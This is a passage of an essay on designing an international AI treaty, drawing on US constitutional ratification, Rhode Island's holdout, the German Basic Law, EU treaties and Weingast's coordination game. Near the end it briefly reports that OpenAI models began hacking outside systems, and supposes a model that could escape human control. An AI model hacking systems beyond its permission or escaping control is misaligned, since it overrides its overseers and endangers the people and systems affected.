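This was a free-riding problem. Suppose each dollar a state paid bought $3 worth of defence and good credit, spread evenly over thirteen equal states. The Union would gain a net $2, but the state that paid would get back only 23 cents. Resentment made the problem worse. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who complained that every state used the probable default of the others as its excuse for not paying.

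On this account, it is odd that the states paid as much as they did. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, calls this a fundamental mystery and reports that another economist, Russell Sobel, denies that the states had a free-riding problem at all. The states may have paid partly because some payments benefited the state that made them. About a fifth of the total came in "indents", certificates that Congress had issued to its American creditors as interest. A state that accepted indents from its taxpayers helped its own citizens get paid. Governments might likewise be much more willing to fund AI testing institutes at home, which have local benefits, than to give up a training run.

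### Laws for people instead of states

Alexander Hamilton gave the best-known diagnosis in December 1787 in *The Federalist 15*, one of a series of essays urging New York to accept a new constitution. He argued that the basic mistake was to make laws for states instead of for the people in them. Requisitions were legally binding, but in practice they were "mere recommendations".

Hamilton reasoned that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that a penalty has to come from either a court or an army. A court can punish a person, but if a state ignores a court's ruling, only force is left. A union that makes laws for states must therefore either tolerate disobedience or go to war over it.

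His remedy was to give the Union authority over individuals. Under the Articles, Congress asked Virginia for money, and Virginia's legislature decided whether to send it. Under the new constitution, Congress could put a duty on imported goods, and a federal official at the port would collect it from the merchant without needing the legislature's approval. If the merchant refused to pay, the official could seize the cargo and a federal court could hear the case. Customs duties supplied most of the federal government's income in the 1790s.

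Hamilton accepted that independent nations could make alliances for precise purposes, but pointed out that European governments had broken many of them almost as soon as they made them. He also doubted that concern for reputation would make governments behave well, because people feel less shame over a bad act when they share the blame with a group. By his standard, the Council of Europe's AI convention is an alliance, while the EU AI Act is a law because the European Commission can fine a developer without asking the developer's government to do it.

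### Nine states out of thirteen

Congress had already tried to fix its finances by amending the Articles, which required the consent of every state legislature. In February 1781 it proposed a 5% import duty to pay the war debt. Rhode Island alone refused, in November 1782, which defeated the proposal (CSAC, *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island*, 2023).

The convention that drafted the new constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 avoided this rule. Under Article VII, the constitution would take effect once conventions in nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that did. A single state could therefore no longer block the others, though none would be bound without its consent.

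The legal basis for this was weak. James Madison, one of the main drafters, admitted in *Federalist No. 40* that the convention had departed from its instructions, but thought it absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve. In *The Federalist 43* (1788), he appealed mainly to necessity. He also suggested treating the Articles as a treaty. If one party breaks a treaty, he argued, the others are free to declare it void, and the states had broken the Articles many times. (Modern treaty law is stricter. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the breach must be serious, and the other parties must normally all agree before they can end the treaty for everyone.)

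New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, which was legally enough for the constitution to take effect. But a union without Virginia, the largest state, or New York, which separated New England from the rest, would have been weak. Virginia ratified four days later by 89 votes to 79, before the news from New Hampshire had arrived. New York's convention had opened with 46 opponents of the constitution and 19 supporters, but it ratified by 30 to 27 in July. By then the delegates could no longer keep the old union by voting no, so they had to choose between joining the new one and staying outside it. The later states in the ten-state example face a similar choice once enough others have joined.

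### North Carolina and Rhode Island

Two states remained outside. According to NCpedia, an encyclopedia of the state, North Carolina's convention voted 184 to 84 in August 1788 neither to ratify nor to reject the constitution, and asked for a declaration of rights first. A second convention ratified it by 194 to 77 in November 1789. NCpedia attributes the change partly to George Washington's election as president, a press campaign by supporters and Madison's proposal for a bill of rights.

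Rhode Island resisted more strongly. It sent no delegates to Philadelphia, and in a referendum in March 1788 its voters rejected the constitution by 2,714 to 238. The result exaggerates the opposition, because supporters in the two main ports, Newport and Providence, boycotted the vote. Only one of Providence's roughly 500 voters took part, and he voted against the constitution.

The state had a financial reason to wait. Its government was paying off its war debt in paper money, which had lost more than nine-tenths of its value by October 1789, and creditors who refused the paper lost their claims. The constitution banned state paper money. By September 1789 the state had paid or cancelled the whole debt, and the governing party became willing to compromise. A government could use the same tactic with an AI treaty by staying out until its developers had finished the training run that the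 treaty would prohibit. It would give up little by joining afterwards, and it would still have the model.

Congress also put pressure on Rhode Island by setting 15 January 1790 as the date when trade sanctions would begin unless the state called a convention. The state called the convention two days late, on the governor's casting vote, but in March the delegates went home without voting on the constitution. On 18 May the US Senate voted 13 to 8 for a bill to cut off all trade with Rhode Island by land and sea. Anyone who broke the ban could lose their goods, pay a $500 fine and spend up to six months in prison. The bill also demanded $25,000 from the state for its share of the old Union's expenses. Senator William Maclay of Pennsylvania, who opposed the bill, compared it to a robber's use of a dagger.

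Some of the pressure came from inside Rhode Island. John Adams wrote to William Ellery on 19 May 1790 that if the inland towns still refused, the seaports should adopt the constitution themselves and ask Congress for protection. Providence told its delegates to prepare to do this with Newport and other towns if the convention voted no.

Rhode Island ratified the constitution on 29 May, 34 votes to 32. Five opponents of the constitution voted for it and four did not vote. If all nine had voted against it, it would have lost 41 to 29.

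The trade bill never became law. The House of Representatives was still considering it when news of the vote arrived, and then dropped it, according to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*. The threat of the bill probably mattered, but the vote was so close that several other things could have decided it, including the towns' threat to secede and the end of the state's debt. A customs post may also have played a part. Ellery had told Adams that the governor's support depended on whether an ally kept his job as customs collector, and Adams replied that this should not be hard to arrange.

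### The Bill of Rights

Supporters of the constitution also made a concession. In a speech to Congress on 8 June 1789, Madison proposed amendments to protect freedom of speech and religion, trial by jury and other rights, partly to bring in the two states that had not yet ratified "as soon as possible". He believed most opponents disliked the constitution because it lacked these protections, not because of how it organised the government.

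Madison refused to reopen the structure of the government or its main powers, and offered only amendments that he thought two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states would accept. Many opponents had wanted more, such as limits on federal taxation. Bowling (1988), in *A Tub to the Whale*, describes a Congress that proposed the amendments reluctantly. The title refers to an old story that sailors threw an empty tub to a whale to distract it from their ship. A critic of the constitution had used this image in 1788 to predict that the amendments would be a distraction.

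The Bill of Rights later became one of the most important parts of American law, but the constitution's supporters gave up little at the time because it left the new government's power to tax intact. Both states joined before the amendments took effect in December 1791, so they were accepting a promise. It was easier to believe because Congress had already sent the text to the states.

Earlier concessions had given away much more. At Philadelphia the small states won equal votes in the Senate. The southern states won extra seats in the House by counting three-fifths of their enslaved population, and they also won a guarantee that Congress would not ban the import of slaves before 1808. Enslaved people had no say in this bargain. Governments negotiating over AI could also win each other's consent through terms that harm people who are not represented, for instance by exempting military systems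 that they would use in other countries.

### Bavaria and the Basic Law

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, had a different rule for states that refused. It would apply in all the *Länder*, the German states, once the parliaments of two-thirds of them approved it. Ten of the eleven did. Bavaria's parliament, which thought the Basic Law gave the states too little power, rejected it by 101 votes to 63, according to a newspaper report reproduced in CVCE's *German Basic Law comes into force*. But the parliament also agreed that the Basic Law would bind Bavaria if enough other states approved it.

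The two votes let Bavarian politicians record their objection without trying to leave the country. Some treaties use a similar method for later changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and members that voted no must still comply. An AI treaty could let members lower a compute limit this way as algorithms improved. But a government would first have to trust the others enough to accept decisions it might dislike.

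Bavaria also had little choice. American, British and French forces occupied West Germany, and their governments had set the two-thirds rule. The three commanders approved the final text in the *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949). An AI treaty would have no such authority behind it.

### The European constitution

The European Union signed a constitutional treaty in 2004 that would have replaced its existing treaties with a single text. The House of Commons' *The Future of the European Constitution* explained that all 25 members had to ratify it before it could take effect. French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005. Dutch voters also rejected it on 1 June, with 61.5% against, according to IFES, an organisation that tracks elections. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the drafters had expected the treaty to pass and had no clear procedure for a rejection.

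Most of the other members approved the treaty, but it never took effect. The members could hardly have gone ahead without France, a founding member and one of the largest, even if the rule had allowed it.

The unanimity rule did not stop reform permanently. The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 kept much of the failed text but dropped the word "constitution". Irish voters rejected it in 2008, then accepted it in 2009 after the other governments promised that Ireland would keep its seat on the European Commission and its control over matters such as taxation. In December 2011 Britain blocked a change to the EU treaties on budget discipline, so 25 of the 27 members signed a separate treaty the following March. Only 12 of the 17 countries that used the euro had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, and countries that did not ratify it could not get new loans from the euro area's rescue fund.

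| Proposal | Approval needed | Whom it would bind | Who refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American import duty (1781) | All 13 states | All 13 | Rhode Island | Failed |
| US Constitution (1787) | 9 of 13 states | States that ratified | North Carolina and Rhode Island, at first | Took effect; both joined later |
| German Basic Law (1949) | Two-thirds of the states | All the states | Bavaria | Took effect, including in Bavaria |
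| European constitutional treaty (2004) | All 25 members | All 25 | France and the Netherlands | Failed |
| European budget treaty (2012) | 12 of 17 euro countries | States that ratified | Britain and the Czech Republic | Took effect; the Czech Republic joined later |

### What an AI treaty could copy

A threshold like Article VII's would be easy to write into an AI treaty, and no existing agreement would have to be set aside first. Choosing the states is harder, because any state named as essential could block the treaty, as Rhode Island blocked the import duty. The American threshold worked because almost any nine states would have formed a union that the others had reason to join. An AI coalition would have to offer something comparable, such as a large shared market.

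Rhode Island also shows that pressure works better when part of the holdout state wants to join. The merchants of Providence had more to lose from a trade ban than the farmers who controlled the legislature. California is perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. The US Constitution forbids states to join treaties, but California could put the same testing rules into state law. Congress could override that law, or a court might strike it down for interfering with foreign policy. The US Supreme Court did so in 2000 with a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma.

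Like the Bill of Rights, the best concessions would reassure doubtful governments without weakening the main rule. A treaty that limits training could guarantee that inspectors will never copy a model's weights, and that members may not use inspections to restrict ordinary commercial AI. A general exemption for national security would be more popular with the United States and China, but it would undo the limit.

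Hamilton's remedy would be the hardest to copy, since it would require an international agency that could license developers, fine them and take them to court without going through their governments. European courts already let people enforce some EU law directly, but only because national judges cooperate. The White House accord of September 2026 works more like a requisition, because nobody can make the companies keep it. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution".

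### Why AI holdouts would be harder to bring in

The states that refused the US Constitution were weak compared with those that had accepted it. In the 1790 census, Rhode Island had less than 2% of the American population and North Carolina about 10%. Both were surrounded by member states and the sea, and Rhode Island's merchants depended on trade with its neighbours. The Senate could threaten to cut Rhode Island off because this would have harmed the other states very little. The most likely holdouts from an AI treaty, the United States and China, have most of the frontier developers and two of the world's largest markets.

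Holdouts that can manage alone may never join. New Zealand took part in early talks about an Australian federation in the 1890s but decided not to join, and it has stayed out since the federation began in 1901. It was about 2,000 kilometres from Australia and traded mostly with Britain.

The American states also had much more in common than today's AI powers. They had fought a war together, most of their leaders spoke the same language and used similar laws, and they had shared a Congress for more than a decade. Even the states that refused wanted some kind of union. Rhode Island's legislature wrote to Washington in September 1789 to affirm its loyalty. The United States and China both fear losing control of AI, but each also sees the other as a main reason to build it faster.

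The states also had time to wait. Rhode Island ratified 32 months after the Philadelphia convention ended, and the delay did no lasting damage to the Union. In that time, a frontier AI developer could train several new models, and a holdout might no longer need anything the treaty's members could offer.

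## Why governments obey constitutions that nobody outside enforces

On September 29, 2026, President Trump said the White House accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way" and called it "a form of protection", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

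The accord's lack of penalties doesn't by itself make it unlike a constitution. A constitution limits the same government that commands the police and the army, so nobody stronger can punish that government for breaking it. If an American president refused to leave office after losing an election, soldiers, officials and members of Congress would have to decide for themselves whether to keep obeying. So far, every president who lost has left office. The accord would resemble a constitution if enough people were likely to act together against a company that broke it.

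### A weakness that constitutional and international law share

*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) argues that constitutional law has all the features that make people doubt international law, including the lack of an enforcer. It distinguishes law that a state applies to ordinary people from law that applies to the state itself. A court can jail a bank robber because the police are stronger than the robber, but when it rules against the government, it has to rely on the government's own officials to carry out the ruling.

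In a 1788 letter to Thomas Jefferson, James Madison called bills of rights "parchment barriers" that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated. He put more trust in giving officials personal reasons to resist each other. He expected members of Congress to defend its powers against the president because they wanted to keep those powers.

Goldsmith and Levinson also apply to constitutions the doubt that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about shallow treaties. Governments may obey many constitutional rules only because they rarely want to break them. The US Supreme Court has rarely opposed a united national majority, and when it resisted Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, the backlash nearly destroyed it. But the powerful also obey some rules that work against their interests. California accepts the same number of senators as Wyoming, and popular presidents leave after two terms.

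The legal scholar Michael Glennon challenged a narrower version of this comparison, about the power to wage war. *When Constitutional Rules May No Longer Be Law* (Dehn, 2018) reports two of his objections. The first is that states may do anything that international law does not forbid, whereas the American government may do only what its constitution authorises. The second is that states chose not to create a central enforcer, while the US Constitution has enforcement mechanisms.

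Dehn replies that both systems have central enforcement, though it is imperfect in each. The UN Security Council can legally order the use of force, but any permanent member can block it. American courts similarly depend on the other branches to enforce their rulings. President Eisenhower had to send troops to Arkansas to carry out the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation.

Glennon's second objection still has some merit, because the US government did send troops to Arkansas, and the Security Council has no army of its own. The difference matters for AI companies because the government's police normally enforce court orders against a developer, though not orders against the government itself.

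*Law for Leviathan* (Levinson 2024) extends the argument to book length. In *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, Hakimi (2025) objects that Levinson still judges law by whether it controls people, and so overlooks what legal authority does apart from coercion. For example, an agreement among governments on what counts as an AI incident would change what they could plausibly say to each other, even if nobody could force them to report one. Writing on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Patterson argues in a review of the 2009 article that game theory may explain why states comply with law but can't explain why they ought to.

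Goldsmith and Levinson themselves point out that people within a country usually share more interests and values than the world's governments do, which makes it easier for them to agree on what a violation is and to respond together. This is the most important reason for caution in comparing international law to a constitution. International law may be harder to enforce, even though both lack an outside enforcer.

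### One ruler and two groups

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that a constitution can work without an enforcer because it is more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on than like a contract, which needs someone to enforce it. Each driver keeps to the right because the others do. Peter Ordeshook made a similar argument in *Constitutional Stability* (1992).

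Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applied this idea to rulers who might violate citizens' rights. In an illustrative version of the game, a ruler governs two groups, A and B. If the ruler respects everyone's rights, each group gets 8 and the ruler gets 1 from holding office. The ruler can also take 3 from B. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. B then keeps its property and the ruler loses office.

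| After the ruler tries to take 3 from B | Ruler gets | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Only B resists | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Only A resists | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the game is played only once, A has no reason to help, because it gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting. B expects this and gives in, so the ruler can exploit B as long as A stays out.

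The outcome can change if the game repeats. Suppose that if A once fails to help B, neither group helps the other again, and the ruler then exploits one of them in every round. If *q* is the chance that the ruler picks A, then A risks losing 3*q* in each later round to save 1 now. If A values each round at *δ* times the one before it, where *δ* is between 0 and 1, it does better to help when

*δ* > 1/(1 + 3*q*).

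If A is as likely as B to be the next target, A helps B whenever *δ* is above 0.4. If A thinks its own risk is one in ten, it helps only when *δ* is above about 0.77. A ruler can therefore stay safe by convincing one group that it will always be favoured. But if both groups are ready to resist, the ruler gets 0 by overstepping and 1 by staying within the limits, so the limits hold without a fight.

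Both groups also have to recognise the same acts as violations. B gets 5 if it gives in. If it resists, it gets 7 if A joins in and 4 if A doesn't, so it should resist only if it thinks the chance that A will join is above one in three. When the rule is vague, B might put that chance at 20% and give in. A written rule that both groups know could raise B's estimate to 50% without making either group stronger.

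Weingast's historical example is England's revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s King Charles II drove the Whigs, one of the two main parties, out of many local offices, and the rival Tories mostly accepted this. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories. Leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what a king could not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent, so that both parties would recognise the next violation.

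Experiments give the theory some support. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) had participants repeatedly play a game of this kind, in which a leader could exploit some subordinates at a time. Subordinates resisted about as often when each player was a group as when each was an individual. Letting them communicate helped deter the leader. Unlike the leader in the experiment, real rulers can use secret police, and they often begin by restricting communication.

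### Why institutions become costly to abandon

A constitution also lasts because people make long-term plans that depend on it, as Levinson argues in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). Politicians spend careers learning how to win Senate elections, parties organise around states, and companies sign contracts that assume the courts will still exist in ten years. Replacing the Senate would put these investments at risk, and nobody could be sure of liking its replacement. California would gain from a Senate based on population, but it probably gains far more from belonging to a stable country with a common market and currency.

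A government may obey an inconvenient rule even when breaking it would bring no immediate punishment, partly because breaking one rule can make people doubt the others, including those the government relies on.

An AI treaty would have none of this support on its first day, but it could build some by providing services that people use. If hospitals, banks and insurers in 30 countries relied on a shared safety certificate, a government that left the treaty would make its own companies' products harder to sell. A government would lose much less by leaving a treaty that only limited training, because a developer that obeys such a limit mostly just waits. This is a good reason to put the limit and the services in the same treaty.

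### Courts without purse or sword

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have no influence over "either the sword or the purse". Their rulings can have little effect without support from the other branches of government. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The share rose to roughly 90% by the early 1970s, after Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from segregated schools and the courts had issued tougher orders.

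One reason governments may nevertheless support independent courts is as insurance against losing power. A party that expects to lose power within a few years may want a court that will protect it from its successors, even though that court will sometimes rule against it now. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) used this to explain why South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia set up constitutional courts of different strengths. The party that dominated Taiwan's transition to democracy needed this insurance less than the parties in South Korea, where several had a realistic chance of winning.

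A court can also help citizens coordinate. In the game, when a court finds that the ruler has broken the rules, both groups learn of it at once, so each has more reason to expect the other to resist. The court doesn't need an army for this, but people need to believe its rulings.

Researchers distinguish approval of a court's latest decision from loyalty to the court itself. They usually measure loyalty by asking people whether they would abolish the court or cut its powers after decisions they disliked. *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998) compared the United States and many European countries and found that older courts tended to have more of this loyalty. This is probably because an old court has pleased different groups at different times, and each group remembers the decisions it liked.

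Roosevelt's plan to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court tested this loyalty in 1937. He had just won 46 of the 48 states, and the court had been striking down his economic programme. Yet polls generally found more people against the plan than for it, and the Senate sent it back to committee by 70 votes to 20. It is hard to say how much public loyalty contributed to the plan's defeat, because the court had begun to uphold Roosevelt's laws that spring.

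Loyalty can also decline. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court fell from 36% in 2021 to 25% in June 2022, just before the court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Gibson later found that the ruling had reduced loyalty to the court as well as approval of its work.

International courts start with less public goodwill than national courts do. Gibson and Caldeira found in the 1990s that the European Court of Justice had little public goodwill, although governments mostly obeyed it. Its authority probably came more from the national judges who applied its rulings than from the public. An AI court would start with even less goodwill, and perhaps with no national judges willing to apply its rulings.

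### How long constitutions last and what they deliver

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) estimates that more than half of constitutions will not last 20 years. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at 16 years. If these failed at a constant rate, about a fifth would be gone within five years, and only about one in nine would last 50.

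A short life isn't always a failure, since a country may replace a bad constitution with a better one. But these figures give little reason to expect an AI treaty to last simply because governments call it a constitution.

*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics as well as help citizens coordinate against violations. People who expect to lose everything if their opponents win have little reason to accept defeat. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. The conflict over slavery led to civil war in 1861. A race for superintelligence could raise the stakes in a similar way. If American and Chinese leaders each believed that losing the race would mean permanent domination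 by the other country, neither government would have much reason to keep a rule that might make it lose.

Even a constitution that lasts may not protect the rights it lists. North Korea's constitution promises freedom of speech, while Australia, which has no national bill of rights, protects speech far better in practice. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared what constitutions promised with what governments did between 1981 and 2010. They found many "sham" constitutions, which promised far more than governments delivered, and "modest" ones in countries that delivered more than they promised.

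In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Versteeg used data on 186 countries to compare rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming unions and political parties, with those they exercise individually, such as free speech. Only the organisational rights were associated with better treatment in practice. A union loses power if the government bans strikes, and it has members, money and lawyers to fight the ban. A person whose newspaper article is censored usually lacks those resources.

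These are statistical associations, and a country that already tolerates unions may be more likely to put union rights in its constitution. But the explanation fits the Bangladesh factory accord, under which two union federations took brands to arbitration. The explanation suggests that an AI treaty should give specific organisations the right to complain and the money to do so, instead of relying on the general public to defend a right to safety.

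### Who would play the citizens' part?

Suppose a powerful state breaks an AI treaty. The other members are in the position of groups A and B, and the powerful state can try to divide them. It might offer Japan early access to its best model while ignoring a complaint from Brazil. If Japan thinks it will always be a favoured partner, *q* is low and Japan will probably say nothing.

A danger that threatens everyone is easier to resist, at least in theory. If the ruler in the game took 3 from each group, each would get 7 if both resisted and 5 if neither did. Neither would be doing the other a favour, so they wouldn't need a history of helping each other. Each would only need to believe that the other had a better than one in three chance of resisting. A model that could escape human control might create this kind of shared danger, but only if both governments believed it could escape.

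AI rules differ from constitutions in that a state or developer that sees a rival break a training limit can often gain by breaking it too, whereas a citizens' group cannot profit by copying a king's abuse of power. Madison expected ambitious officials to restrain each other, but competition among ambitious AI companies might push them to develop AI faster. The signatories of the White House accord have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures, but they also have a reason to tolerate lax standards that apply to all of them.

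A developer's staff are probably the people best placed to notice a breach. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, point out that rulers need administrators to carry out their orders. In their model, administrators are more likely to refuse an illegal order if they expect to be punished for obeying it once the ruler has lost power. Their choices also depend on what they expect other administrators to do. An engineer whose manager asks for a prohibited training run faces a similar choice. An engineer who refuses alone may just be fired, but might stop the run if 50 colleagues refuse too.

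AI companies' staff have shown that they can act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But the OpenAI staff were overruling the board that was supposed to keep the company to its mission, and many of them owned shares whose value was at stake. Staff may therefore be as willing to help a company resist its overseers as to make it follow the rules.

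Staff concerns are easier to dismiss when there is no agreed limit to point to. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a law had required the models to pass a specific test first, those employees could have cited a breach, not just their own judgement.

Investors have more power than staff but mixed motives. Basu also reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to others, so they may accept risks that the public would not. Investors would be more useful if a breach automatically made the company lose something they cared about, such as its insurance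 or its right to sell in Europe.

Citizens of a democracy can vote against a government that tolerates dangerous AI, but usually only every few years. Chinese citizens cannot do this, so an agreement that relied on public pressure would restrain the United States more than China, and Washington would have good reason to object.

### Red lines as coordination points

In AI policy, a red line is something that no developer or government should ever do, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. In Weingast's game, such a line would be valuable because staff, investors and other governments could all recognise the same breach.

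In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) study societies where ordinary people punish offenders, for instance by refusing to trade with them. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so people will do it only if they expect others to join in. They therefore need a shared standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can define it. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that for this kind of enforcement to work, the rules have to be clear, stable, public and general.

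Some possible red lines for AI meet these conditions better than others.

| Possible red line | Would people agree on what counts as a breach? | Would they find out? |
|---|---|---|
| No model with "unacceptable" risks | Rarely, because each developer would define the word | Not reliably |
| No undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations | Usually, except near the limit | Perhaps, with inspections or a whistleblower |
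| No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Mostly, though people might dispute how much an AI system can advise | Probably not before it was used |
| No release of a large model without a published outside test | Yes, if the rule named the test and the testers | Yes |

The last rule would be the best coordination point, although it does the least to address danger before release. A limit on training covers that danger, but outsiders may never learn of a breach. If only one intelligence agency knows of a breach, other governments cannot be sure enough of it to act, or sure that the rest know about it.

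A compute limit is especially hard to keep stable, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. If governments adjusted the limit every few months, people might lose track of it. One compromise would be to change it once a year, on a fixed date and by a published method.

A clear line can also fail because enforcing it demands too much of governments. In 2012 President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the British parliament voted against military action by 285 to 272, and Obama decided to ask Congress before acting. Congress never held a full vote. The threat did have some effect, since Syria then agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. But although the line was clear, the governments that had objected most strongly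 hesitated to take on the burden of defending it. Members of an AI treaty should therefore agree on the response along with the line, and begin with a response they are able and willing to carry out.

The US-China understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions is an obvious candidate for a red line, but the two governments would first have to agree which decisions it covers.

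### How an AI court could earn legitimacy

An AI court would be weakest when it first opened, and one early ruling against a powerful member could destroy it. In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, ruled that Zimbabwe had unlawfully taken land from white farmers. Zimbabwe rejected the ruling, and the bloc's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 instead of enforcing it. They later agreed that a new tribunal should not hear cases from individuals.

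In *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down acts of Congress without giving President Jefferson an order he could defy. William Marbury wanted Jefferson's administration to deliver his appointment as a justice of the peace, and Chief Justice John Marshall had reason to think Jefferson would ignore an order to do so. The court decided that Marbury had a right to the job, but that Congress had violated the constitution by letting him bring this kind of case directly to the Supreme Court. The court did not strike down another federal law until 1857.

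An AI court could likewise begin with disputes in which both sides want an answer. It might decide whether a safety certificate from one member meets another's standards, or whether two governments have counted the same chips differently. Developers would bring many of these cases and use the court regularly, so they would have something to lose if a government attacked it. This would give the court the sort of organised support that Chilton and Versteeg found in unions and parties.

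The judges would also need to show that they treat powerful members like everyone else. If the court always avoided conflict with its strongest members, smaller states would conclude that it existed to protect those members. A ruling against the United States over a minor certificate, which Washington could easily obey, would be good practice for a harder case. The court should also include technical experts whom both American and Chinese officials trust, and publish its reasons in language that engineers and journalists can follow.

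The main difficulty is that a court needs time to build a reputation. The Supreme Court had decades, but frontier developers release new models every few months. An AI court that spent ten years on certificates might become highly respected but miss the most important case in the meantime. Governments could save time by giving the job to an existing court or arbitration body, but its reputation in trade or border disputes might not carry over to AI.

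The insurance motive may also weaken with time. If American and Chinese leaders are both unsure who will have the best AI in five years, each has some reason to want a court that would restrain the other. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead, which suggests that such doubt is still reasonable. A government certain of a permanent lead would have little need for the court's protection, so the two countries would probably find it easier to agree on a court before either was certain.
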